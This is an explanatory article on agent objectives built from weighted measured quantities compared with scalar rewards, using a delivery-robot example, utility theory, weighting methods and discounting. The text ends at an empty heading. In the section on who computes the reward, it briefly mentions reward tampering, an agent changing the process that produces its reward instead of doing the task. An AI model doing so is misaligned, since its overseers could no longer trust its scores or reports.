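# Agent objectives built from several measured quantities, compared with scalar reward signals

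## Objectives, rewards and measured quantities

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot that carries parcels or a language model that operates a computer. Its objective is the standard for ranking the results it could bring about. A designer can write it as a formula over several measured quantities, such as deliveries made, energy used and people endangered, with a weight for each quantity and a discount for later results. People often contrast such a formula with a scalar reward signal, a single number that the agent receives from outside after each action and learns to increase. The choice of objective affects safety, because a robot whose objective includes only parcels delivered gains nothing by slowing down near pedestrians.

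### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent has a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it enters a new state and receives a number, called the reward. Everything outside the agent is called the environment. The state has to include everything about the past that still affects the future. For a delivery robot, it would include position, battery charge, the parcels on board and probably how crowded the pavement is.

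A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to go home when the battery falls below a fifth of its charge. A policy can also give probabilities, such as taking the side street nine times in ten. Training adjusts the policy, using the reward signal as evidence of what worked.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. An agent that aims for a high return will sometimes accept a low reward now to get more reward later. For example, a robot gets no reward while it charges, but charging can prevent a much longer period without reward if its battery would otherwise run out in the street. Since outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent usually aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes under a given policy.

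A utility function scores outcomes so that better ones get higher numbers. Unlike a reward signal, it can rank outcomes without its value being sent anywhere. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that picking the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards is one case of the older principle of maximising expected utility, with the sum as the utility. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, use "utility" more broadly, for any rule that ranks the outcomes of policies by weighing consequences across time, objectives and uncertainty. Under this definition, the discount factor is part of the utility function.

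### The basic formula

The simplest objective built from several measured quantities is a discounted weighted sum:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(sₜ) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- sₜ is the state at step t, where t counts 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- qᵢ(sₜ) is the reading of measured quantity number i in that state, for example the parcels delivered in the hour just ended. (This assumes that the state includes such tallies. Many papers let the quantity depend on the action and the next state as well, which changes nothing in the arithmetic.)
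- wᵢ is the weight, which fixes how much one unit of quantity i counts. Things to avoid get negative weights.
- Σᵢ adds the weighted readings together, so that each step ends up with one number.
- γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by γᵗ shrinks a result once for every step of delay.
- Σₜ adds up all the steps of the run.
- E takes the average over chance, given the policy that the agent follows.

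J is therefore a score for a policy, and the agent's task is to find the policy that scores highest. Someone has to choose every q, every w and the discount factor γ. The choice of γ is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) stress in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that γ is not a property of the environment. Two agents with different discount factors can arrive at different best policies for the same task.

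Engineers often build objectives from several measured quantities. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot learns to walk through a maze using a reward with five terms. It gets 50 points per unit of progress along the route, 100 for reaching the goal and 0.02 for every step on which it moves forward at more than 5 centimetres a second. It loses 0.5 for touching a wall, and a small amount in proportion to how fast it spins. The weights determine how much of one quantity offsets another. For example, a typical small advance of 0.01 along the route earns 0.5 points, which exactly offsets one contact with a wall.

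*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) describes a robot that learns to move among pedestrians, with a reward that includes penalties for hitting them or passing too close. The main term gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for colliding with a human and −0.05 for colliding with an object. Passing within 20 centimetres of someone without contact brings a penalty of up to 0.025 per step, which grows as the robot gets closer. Two further terms cover progress towards the goal (weight 0.03) and smooth turning (weight 0.0075).

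### A delivery robot

Suppose a company scores a delivery robot each hour on three quantities. It adds 1 for each parcel delivered, and subtracts 0.5 for each kilowatt-hour of energy used and 20 for each near-miss with a pedestrian. The robot can choose a fast plan that goes through a busy shopping street or a careful plan that avoids it.

| Per hour | Weight | Fast plan | Points | Careful plan | Points |
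|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | +1 | 12 | +12 | 9 | +9 |
| Energy (kWh) | −0.5 | 6 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| Near-misses | −20 | 0.3 | −6 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Score | | | 3 | | 6 |

The careful plan wins, 6 to 3, although it delivers a quarter fewer parcels.

The rate of 0.3 near-misses an hour is an average, which is why the formula includes an expectation, E. Assume that no hour contains more than one near-miss. On the fast plan, seven hours in ten have no near-miss and score 9, while the other three score −11, so the average is 3. On the careful plan, an hour scores 7 without a near-miss and −13 with one, but only one hour in twenty has one, so the average is 6. In most hours, the fast plan still scores higher than the careful plan ever can, so someone who watched the robot for a single morning could easily choose the fast plan by mistake.

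The result also depends on the penalty for a near-miss, w. The fast plan scores 9 − 0.3w per hour and the careful plan scores 7 − 0.05w, so both score 6.6 when w = 8. Below 8, the fast plan scores higher. At a penalty of 5, for example, it scores 7.5 and the careful plan scores 6.75. The company's choice of penalty can therefore change which plan scores higher, even when the streets and the robot stay the same.

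If each step lasts an hour, γ is 0.9 and the robot runs forever, the first hour counts in full, the next at 0.9, the one after at 0.81, and the hour seven steps after the first at a little under half. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10, so the fast plan is worth 30 in total and the careful plan 60. Discounting cannot change the order here, because each plan's expected score stays constant from hour to hour and both are multiplied by 10. It could change the order if one plan scored well early and badly later.

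### A weighted sum is already a single number

The inner sum combines the robot's three readings into one number for each hour. If a computer at the depot calculates that number and sends it to the robot, the number is a scalar reward in the ordinary sense, and J is the expected return.

Combining several measured quantities into one scalar reward is ordinary practice in reinforcement learning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, rewards are "always single numbers", but one of the chapter's main examples combines two quantities in its reward. A robot gets +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Another robot, which picks up objects and puts them down, gets +1 per object and loses a little for jerky movement. In the best-known defence of scalar rewards, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton write that "a scalar reward signal can represent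 weighted combinations of objectives" (quoted in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021).

This practice is based on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives at each step. Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out to state the conditions it needs. If the objective is a plain weighted sum of measured quantities with one discount factor, the weighted sum at each step is the single number the hypothesis requires.

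So "several quantities instead of a scalar reward" is a muddled description of a design. It runs together three separate questions:

- How many things does anyone measure?
- When do the measurements become one number?
- Does the agent do the computing, or does something outside it?

The delivery robot can change its answer to any one of these while the other two stay put.

### How many things anyone measures

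For example, a depot computer might send a robot a scalar reward every hour. If the company counts only parcels, the reward averages 12 for the fast plan, which takes a busy street, and 9 for the careful plan, which goes round it, so the robot learns the fast plan. If the company adds an energy meter and a near-miss detector, the averages become 3 and 6, and the robot learns the careful plan. The reward is a single number from outside the robot in both cases, so the improvement in its behaviour comes entirely from measuring more.

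Silver and Sutton (2025), prominent advocates of reward-driven agents, propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn from signals that arise in the world. They list dozens of candidates, from energy consumption and error rates to exam results and carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked an assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken into one scalar reward. The user's reports of satisfaction could later correct how the network combines these measurements.

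### When the measurements become one number

The depot computer could instead leave out the weights and record all three quantities each hour as a list, which averages (12, 6, 0.3) for the fast plan and (9, 4, 0.05) for the careful one. When an agent receives such a list instead of a single number, researchers call the list a vector reward. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as one reward for each objective and note that such lists give only a partial ranking. The fast plan is better on parcels but worse on energy and near-misses, so the lists alone cannot settle which plan is better. Choosing between the plans requires a combining rule, a function that turns each list into one number or at least ranks the lists.

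Over the endless run the discounted totals come to (120, 60, 3) and (90, 40, 0.5). Applying the weights at this late stage gives 120 − 30 − 60 = 30 and 90 − 20 − 10 = 60, the same scores as before. This is no accident. With a weighted sum and a single discount factor, the order of the operations makes no difference:

J = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ qᵢ(sₜ) ]

With a weighted sum, the company gets the same result whether it weights each hour's quantities and then adds up the hours, or adds up the hours and then weights the totals. With other combining rules, the order can matter. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish applying the rule to the average totals across runs from applying it to each run's totals and then averaging the results. Unless the rule is a weighted sum, these two methods can favour different policies.

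Even where the scores agree, waiting to combine the quantities has a practical advantage. Suppose the company decides next month that the penalty for a near-miss should be 5. It can use the lists to calculate new totals of 75 for the fast plan and 67.5 for the careful one. The old scores of 30 and 60 wouldn't be enough, because they don't show how much near-misses contributed to each.

Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which this determines the method. In one, the weights are unknown during planning but known before anyone has to act. Their example is a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every price, then pick from the set each morning. For the delivery robot, with its other weights fixed, two plans are enough. The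 fast plan is best for any near-miss penalty below 8, and the careful plan for any above it. In the other situation, nobody can state the weights. A new train line might spoil a beautiful view, and a committee may find it much easier to choose between actual plans than to put a number on the view beforehand. The committee still combines the quantities, but only when it chooses and without a formula.

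### Who does the computing

Finally, the same hourly weighted sum of the three quantities can be calculated in different places. In one version, the depot computer scores each hour from its records and sends the result to the robot, which learns by trial and error that the careful plan scores higher. In another, the robot's own planning software predicts the parcels, energy and near-misses for each plan, applies the weights, and picks the plan that scores 6 over the one that scores 3 before the robot leaves the depot. Both versions rank the plans the same way, but the robot with the planner has to predict consequences, while the robot scored by the depot computer can learn without ever having the formula. Sending the score from the depot to the robot also opens a route to reward tampering, where an agent changes the process that produces or reports its reward instead of doing the task.

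*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so "outside" the agent can still mean inside the robot's casing. A robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment. The calculation of the reward always does, because it defines the task. The agent may know how the calculation works, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the part that issues the reward signal the critic. He places an animal's critic in its nervous system and warns against treating the agent as the whole animal or robot when it is only the component that learns from reward. A scoring chip inside the delivery robot would therefore still count as external if the learning component could not rewrite it.

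Textbooks draw this line in different places. Murphy's opening diagram shows the agent working out its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal, but a few pages later Murphy gives the standard model, in which the environment sends the rewards. The calculation can also be split between the environment and the agent. Cameras at the depot might count the near-misses and send the robot all three tallies as a vector reward, leaving the robot to apply the weights and compute its score.

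## Choosing the quantities, their scales and their weights

The delivery robot's score adds parcels, energy and near-misses at fixed rates, so one more parcel always offsets two more kilowatt-hours, regardless of what else happened that hour. Multi-attribute utility theory, which calls measured quantities "attributes", provides tests of whether someone's preferences have this form. The field developed in the 1960s and 1970s around decisions such as where to build an airport, and its standard text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

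### Deciding what to measure

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, recommends asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is nothing more to say. A car buyer might start by counting safety features such as side bars, which matter because they reduce injuries in a crash. Reducing injuries is the real objective, and the features are a means to it, but they are much easier to count. The delivery company also cares about injuries, but a robot might run for years without causing one, which would leave it almost nothing to learn from. Near-misses are a reasonable substitute as long as they rise and fall with injuries.

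Overlapping quantities cause a different problem, double counting. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost, which already includes maintenance. A separate penalty for maintenance would count it twice. If a company subtracts points from a robot's score for energy use and again for the electricity bill, it penalizes the robot twice for each kilowatt-hour.

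### When a sum is the right form

The mildest test applies to outcomes that are certain. A pair of quantities is preferentially independent of the rest if the acceptable trade-offs between the two stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Parcels and energy pass this test if the company would use two more kilowatt-hours to deliver an extra parcel, whether the hour has no near-miss or one. If there are at least three quantities and every pair passes, then under some technical conditions, such as continuity, a sum of separate functions, one for each quantity, can rank all outcomes that are certain.

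Those functions may be curved. In an example from *Multi-criteria analysis*, extra office space is worth a lot up to about 250 square metres and much less after that. A weighted sum of raw readings, like the robot's, also requires every function to be a straight line, so that the twelfth parcel counts as much as the first. Abbas gives a case where this fails, because the money that would compensate someone for losing some of their air depends on how much air they have left.

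When outcomes are uncertain, the company also needs consistent preferences between gambles, which this literature calls lotteries. A quantity is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the levels of the others. For example, if parcels delivered are utility independent of energy used, a company that prefers nine parcels for certain to a coin toss between six and thirteen will do so whether the robot uses four kilowatt-hours or six. Keeney (1971) arrived at this condition in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* by generalising an earlier one about attitudes to risk. The condition can be demanding. For wealth to be utility independent of health, falling ill must not change someone's willingness to gamble with money.

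Additive independence is stronger still. It requires that preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each quantity separately, not on which levels occur together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state the central result that a utility function is a sum of one function per quantity exactly when the quantities are additively independent. Many people who use such sums never check whether this condition holds. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria rely on independence, often without stating it.

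### A test with two lotteries

Bacchus and Grove show how a preference can satisfy utility independence but not additive independence. Their example is a person whose utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. The first of two lotteries gives each of these four combinations a 25% chance, and the second gives a 50% chance of both health and wealth and a 50% chance of neither. Each lottery gives a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so any sum of a function of health and a function of wealth must have the same expected value for both. But this person's expected utility is 2 for the first lottery and 2.5 for the second.

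Suppose a hospital robot delivers a drug and the only syringe that fits it, and scores one point for each item that arrives. Under one plan, both items arrive half the time and neither arrives otherwise. Under another, exactly one arrives every time. Both plans average one point, but under the second no patient gets an injection.

### The multiplicative form

A product can capture this kind of interaction. If every group of quantities is utility independent of the remaining ones, a condition called mutual utility independence, the utility function is either a sum or has the form

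1 + kU = (1 + k k₁U₁)(1 + k k₂U₂) … (1 + k kₙUₙ)

Here U is the overall utility and each Uᵢ is the utility of one quantity, all on scales from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The constant kᵢ is the overall utility when quantity i is at its best and every other quantity is at its worst. The constant k measures the interaction between quantities. Setting every quantity to its best level gives 1 + k = (1 + k k₁)(1 + k k₂) … (1 + k kₙ), and k is the solution that is above −1 and not zero.

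*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) explains how to interpret the constants kᵢ. If they add up to 1, the utility function is a plain sum. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and good levels of the quantities are worth more together than separately. In the health and wealth example, dividing the utilities by 5 gives constants of 0.4 and 0.2, so k is 5, the nonzero solution of 1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.2k).

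If the kᵢ add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0 and the quantities partly substitute for each other. For example, if a robot carries two copies of an urgent document and delivering one is worth 0.9 times as much as delivering both, each kᵢ is 0.9 and k is about −0.99. A plan that always delivers exactly one copy then scores 0.9, which is better than the 0.5 scored by a plan with equal chances of delivering both or neither. For the drug and the syringe, the hospital would prefer the plan with equal chances of both or neither.

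Checking every group of quantities would be tedious, but *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that *n* assumptions are enough for *n* quantities. Each assumption involves either a trade-off between two quantities or gambles on one. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport. If utility independence holds only for single quantities and not for groups of them, the formula needs a separate constant for every combination of quantities, so the number of constants roughly doubles with each quantity added.

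Open-ended counts are risky in a product. If one factor becomes negative, it reverses the preference for everything it multiplies, so more parcels could lower the score. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that when utility has no upper or lower limit, such reversals occur unless the utility function is a sum. Sums are safer in this respect, and a designer who wants a product should put limits on the scales.

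According to Keeney's 1975 survey, sums and products are good approximations in many cases where assumptions such as additive independence don't hold exactly. The survey also describes a study in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers fitted a utility function that allowed for interactions to each pilot's judgments, and found that the choices it implied on forty pairs of landings matched the pilot's own satisfactorily.

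The easiest repair is often to choose a different quantity. The hospital could count complete treatments delivered, and a weighted sum would then work. If that is impossible, a designer can put the quantities that interact into one function and keep the rest separate. Bacchus and Grove give conditions for splitting a utility function into overlapping groups like this.

### Weights depend on units

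The robot's weight of −0.5 for energy applies to each kilowatt-hour. Suppose a new meter reports watt-hours and nobody changes the weight. Each hour, the fast plan uses 6,000 watt-hours and the careful plan 4,000, so their scores fall from 3 and 6 to −2,994 and −1,992. A robot that never leaves the depot scores 0, which is higher than both. The company has to divide the weight by 1,000, to −0.0005, to restore the original scores.

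An error that large is easy to notice. A more common mistake is to ask people how important each quantity is and use the answers as weights. Parnell and Trainor (2009) object in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights have no mathematical definition. Suppose the company's manager considers near-misses "five times as important" as parcels. If this means that one near-miss cancels five parcels, the penalty is 5 and the fast plan wins. But it could also mean that cutting near-misses from 0.3 to 0.05 is worth five times as much as raising parcels from 9 to 12, which would make the penalty 60, and the careful plan would win easily.

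### Swing weights

Swing weighting removes the ambiguity by having the manager compare specific changes. The manager imagines an hour with every quantity at its worst level among the available plans: 9 parcels, 6 kWh and 0.3 near-misses. The manager then picks the quantity they would most like to move to its best level. Suppose they pick near-misses. The swing from 0.3 to 0.05 gets 100 points, and the manager rates the others against it, giving 60 points to the swing from 9 parcels to 12 and 20 to the swing from 6 kWh to 4. Dividing each score by the size of its swing gives 400 points per near-miss, 20 per parcel and 10 per kilowatt-hour, the same ratio as the company's original weights of 20, 1 and 0.5.

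A quantity that matters a great deal can therefore get a low swing weight. In *Multi-criteria analysis*, a family is choosing a toaster, and the father cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and gives the £12 spread in price 30 points.

People find it hard to adjust their weights to the range of the options. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects experiments that measured this adjustment with an index, which is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they ignore the range. Two of the studies had averages of 0.34. In a third, direct questions about importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78.

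Monat's car example shows how a partial adjustment can go wrong. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is clearly the best on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other three criteria 0.1 each. On each criterion, the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, so the cheapest car gets 7 points and the most expensive gets 3 because of a $200 difference in price. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. With weights adjusted only as far as an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

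Monat concludes that people should keep their importance weights but use scales with fixed end points. For a television, a buyer might set $6,000 as 0 and $4,000 as 10, so that prices of $5,200 and $5,050 score 4 and 4.75 instead of 0 and 10. This stops small differences from growing into large ones, but it doesn't fully answer Parnell and Trainor's objection, because the weight on price still means something different if the buyer picks other end points. For an agent's objective, the experiments seem to support asking about trade-offs directly. For example, the answer to how many extra parcels would justify one more near-miss is already a weight in raw units.

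### Putting quantities on a common scale

Designers often rescale quantities before weighting them, a step called normalisation. Each method carries an assumption about what the weights mean.

| Method | Rule | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | Keep the raw units and give each one a price in parcels or money | The price holds across the whole range |
| Local scale | The worst available option scores 0 and the best 100 | Someone revises the weights whenever the options change |
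| Global scale | The worst and best plausible levels, chosen in advance, score 0 and 100 | The end points cover future cases, and the weights refer to them |
| Standard deviation | Divide each reading by its usual spread | Before weighting, a typical fluctuation matters equally in every quantity |

*Multi-criteria analysis* advises that the choice between local and global scales should not affect the ranking, but this holds only if the weights change along with the scales. On local scales, with the swing weights from above scaled to add up to 1, the careful plan beats the fast plan by 67 to 33. Adding a reckless plan that nobody would choose, with 12 parcels, 6 kWh and 2 near-misses an hour, stretches the near-miss scale so far that the fast plan's 0.3 scores almost as well as the careful plan's 0.05. If the weights stay the same, the fast plan now wins by 82 to 67. To undo this, the company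 would have to make the near-miss weight 7.8 times as large relative to the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a different weakness, because the spread depends on what the robot has been doing. The standard deviation is about 0.22 on the careful plan, where one hour in twenty has a near-miss, and about 0.46 on the fast plan. If the software keeps recalculating the spread, each near-miss will count less than half as much soon after the robot switches to the fast plan. Software that normalises rewards during training can have the same problem.

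### When the quantities are people's utilities

Sometimes the quantities to combine are the utilities of different people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 implies that, under two premises, the robot's objective must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

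The first premise is that Alice's preferences, Bob's preferences and the robot's combined preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These require a consistent ranking of gambles, with no sudden jumps as the odds change. They also require that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble leaves the preference unchanged. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising an expected utility. The second premise, called Pareto indifference, is that if Alice and Bob are each indifferent between two options, so is the robot. It follows that

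V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, V is the robot's, and c, w₁ and w₂ are constants.

V can depend only on the pair (V₁, V₂), because two options with the same pair leave both people indifferent, and Pareto indifference then requires the robot to be indifferent too. If a fair coin decides between two options, Alice's utility for the coin toss is halfway between her utilities for the options, and the same is true for Bob and the robot. So V has to be halfway whenever V₁ and V₂ are. With other odds, V has to move in the same proportion as V₁ and V₂, so it is a linear function of them.

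The proof doesn't fix the weights, which can even be negative. Pitis allows this on purpose, so that the robot could count a sociopath's wishes against an option. A stronger premise, that the robot prefers whatever everyone else prefers, rules out negative weights. Even then, the premises don't determine how much Alice should count compared with Bob. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 1,000 wouldn't change the preferences they describe, but his weight would have to be divided by 1,000 to keep the robot's choices the same. This is the watt-hour problem again, except that two people's utilities have no agreed conversion rate.

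A designer could score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1, then weight everyone equally. This is an ethical decision, because it gives someone with a mild preference about the room temperature as much influence as someone whose health depends on it.

People can also reject the premises. One coin toss might decide whether Alice and Bob both get a benefit or neither does, while another decides which one of them gets it. Each person has the same odds in both cases, so Pareto indifference requires the robot to be indifferent between the two tosses. Anyone who prefers that Alice and Bob share the same fate has to reject Pareto indifference or one of the axioms. Pitis adds that the theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. If Alice thinks rain is likely and Bob doesn't, their utilities need not combine into a weighted sum.

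### Weights set by experts

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from a reward that was a weighted sum of several signals from the game. According to Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024), people who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards. The researchers also tried a reward that depended only on winning or losing, but the system then trained "an order of magnitude slower" and its progress levelled off for a while midway through training.

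These weights served a different purpose from the delivery company's, because OpenAI's goal was to win and it used the extra signals to help the system learn how. The comparison is therefore evidence that several well-chosen signals can speed up learning, but not that the experts' weights described what anyone ultimately wanted. Some games don't need extra signals. Mathewson notes that the system that mastered Go in 2016 got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing otherwise.

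Experts often need several attempts to design a reward. For a racing system published in 2022, Sony's researchers began by rewarding progress around the track. The system learned to stay behind fast opponents rather than risk a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. Mathewson argues that this approach will not scale to agents that face many new tasks in the real world, because people would have to design a reward by hand for each task.

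### Learning weights from people

One alternative is to show people pairs of results and infer the weights from their choices. A standard model assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores, S(A) and S(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(A) − S(B))))

If the careful plan scores 6 and the fast plan 3, the predicted chance that a manager picks the careful plan is about 95%. A computer then searches for the weights that make the manager's recorded choices most probable.

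A few comparisons can narrow the range considerably. If the weights for parcels and energy are already known and the manager makes no mistakes, preferring the careful plan to the fast one means that the near-miss penalty is above 8. If the manager also prefers the careful plan to a very slow one with 5 parcels, 3 kWh and 0.01 near-misses an hour, the penalty must be below 87.5. But if none of the examples included a near-miss, the choices would provide no information about its weight.

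Weights can also come from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer watches an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's actions are best. Usually many reward functions fit. For example, a human courier who always takes the careful route behaves the same whether the penalty is 9 or 900. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant would instead rely on its user's feedback.

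*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) compares fixed weights with trade-offs that an agent learns from experience. The agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. For example, a penalty of 20 stops a delivery worth 5 but not one worth 50. The learning agent instead counts how often people have rewarded each choice in each kind of situation, and its behaviour converges to those frequencies.

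Whether matching frequencies is desirable depends on the setting. In the model, many copies of the agent face the same situation, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce. If people reward the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies choose the task. A single copy that chose at random in those proportions would be right only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task. The result is therefore a weak argument for making one delivery robot match frequencies, but it is a reason to let the trade-off differ between situations, which fixed weights do not allow.

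Brennan and colleagues also find that later training can undo what an agent has learned from people. Suppose an agent starts as if it had been rewarded once for following a rule and once for breaking it. After people reward it for following the rule 98 times in a row, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If it then moves to a training environment that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule 10% of the time after ten rounds and half the time after 98. The change is slower if the agent has more experience with people, and faster if it forgets old experience. For rules where one violation would be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues consider a built-in prohibition, which later training cannot weaken, but which experience also cannot correct if it is mistaken.

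## How the future is discounted, and what happens when quantities are discounted at different rates

The weights in the delivery robot's objective set how many parcels offset a near-miss when both happen in the same hour. If the near-miss comes days after the parcels, that number also depends on the discount factor. If the designer gives parcels and near-misses different discount factors, the number changes as time passes, which can lead the agent to make good plans and never carry them out.

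### Exponential discounting

Discounting by the same factor γ at every step is called exponential discounting, and the sum of its weights, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for the robot's γ of 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The name is slightly misleading because steps beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and later steps carry the other 35%.

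The same arithmetic describes an agent that might stop working at any time. If a robot has a one in ten chance of breaking down permanently after each hour, it works for ten hours on average, and its expected number of parcels equals the discounted number for a robot that never breaks. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz mention this use in reliability engineering and the more familiar one in finance, where a dollar now is worth more than a dollar next year because its owner can invest it.

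Like the weight on energy, γ depends on units. A factor of 0.9 per hour equals about 0.998 per minute. If the company switches the robot from hourly decisions to one every minute but leaves γ at 0.9, the effective horizon shrinks from ten hours to ten minutes.

Engineers also choose γ for reasons mostly unrelated to what anyone wants. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), a low γ can mean that an agent's actions have no real effect on its return over long timescales, while a γ close to 1 makes the learning updates vary so much that training becomes slow and unstable.

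### Assumptions that lead to the exponential curve

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from assumptions about plans that run forever, without assuming it directly. The assumptions are continuity, sensitivity to what happens in the first period, the existence of a best and a worst plan, independence between periods, and stationarity. His mathematics had gaps, including an unintended requirement that utility be bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, fixed these gaps and stated exactly when preferences can be represented by a discounted sum with a constant discount factor.

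The first of the two most important conditions is that trade-offs between today and tomorrow must not depend on what happens after tomorrow. This would fail for a customer waiting for a machine in three crates, because the first two are useless if the third never comes. The second condition, stationarity, requires that if two plans have the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which plan is preferred. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

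Stationarity makes the discount weights powers of a single number. Suppose the periods have weights 1, d₁, d₂ and so on. The exchange rate between today and tomorrow is d₁, and the rate between tomorrow and the day after is d₂/d₁. Stationarity makes these rates equal, so d₂ = d₁². Repeating the argument gives d₃ = d₁³, d₄ = d₁⁴ and so on.

The factor has to be below 1 because the plans never end. Without discounting, a tiny improvement that lasts forever outweighs any finite loss, so a planner could justify starving one generation to make all later ones slightly better off. HET Website treats sensitivity to the first period as partly an ethical condition for this reason, but also gives the opposing objection that discounting could justify environmental damage whose victims live millions of years from now. For a run of fixed length, γ = 1 doesn't cause this problem.

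### Preferences that reverse as time passes

People do not always discount exponentially. A common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a result t days away has weight 1/(1 + kt). Under this rule, a one-day delay matters less the further away it is. With k = 1, tomorrow counts half as much as today, but day ten counts 10/11 as much as day nine.

Moghimi and colleagues use an example from earlier work, a choice between $1 on some day and $1.10 the day after. An exponential discounter makes the same choice however far away the payments are, taking the larger sum if γ is above about 0.91. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 prefers $1.10 when the payments are a year away, values the two options equally nine days before the first payment, and prefers $1 after that, even though only the time remaining has changed.

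Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who discounts by distance from the present and keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it only if the discount rate is constant. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Weights tied to calendar dates do not cause such changes of plan. Strotz might value champagne more on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that extra value does not change as the day approaches.

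Strotz describes two sensible responses for people who know that their preferences will reverse. They can commit themselves in advance, as he did by taking his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, even though he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Or they can rule out any plan they would later abandon and choose the best of the rest.

A designer can give an artificial agent something close to the first solution by scoring everything from a fixed starting time. The best policy then usually depends on elapsed time as well as the state. Fedus and colleagues' 2019 method for hyperbolic discounting used a policy that ignored elapsed time. Moghimi and colleagues corrected this and got notably better results on Atari games.

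They also show that impatience can't be measured on a single scale. In their grid world, an agent chooses one of six targets, each with its own delay and gamble. An agent that cares only about the average payoff moves from the second-nearest target to the nearest when exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 is replaced by hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. The same change makes two risk-averse agents choose targets further away, with one moving from the third-nearest to the fifth and the other from the fourth to the sixth. The hyperbolic curve is steeper at short delays and flatter at long ones.

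### Work and play

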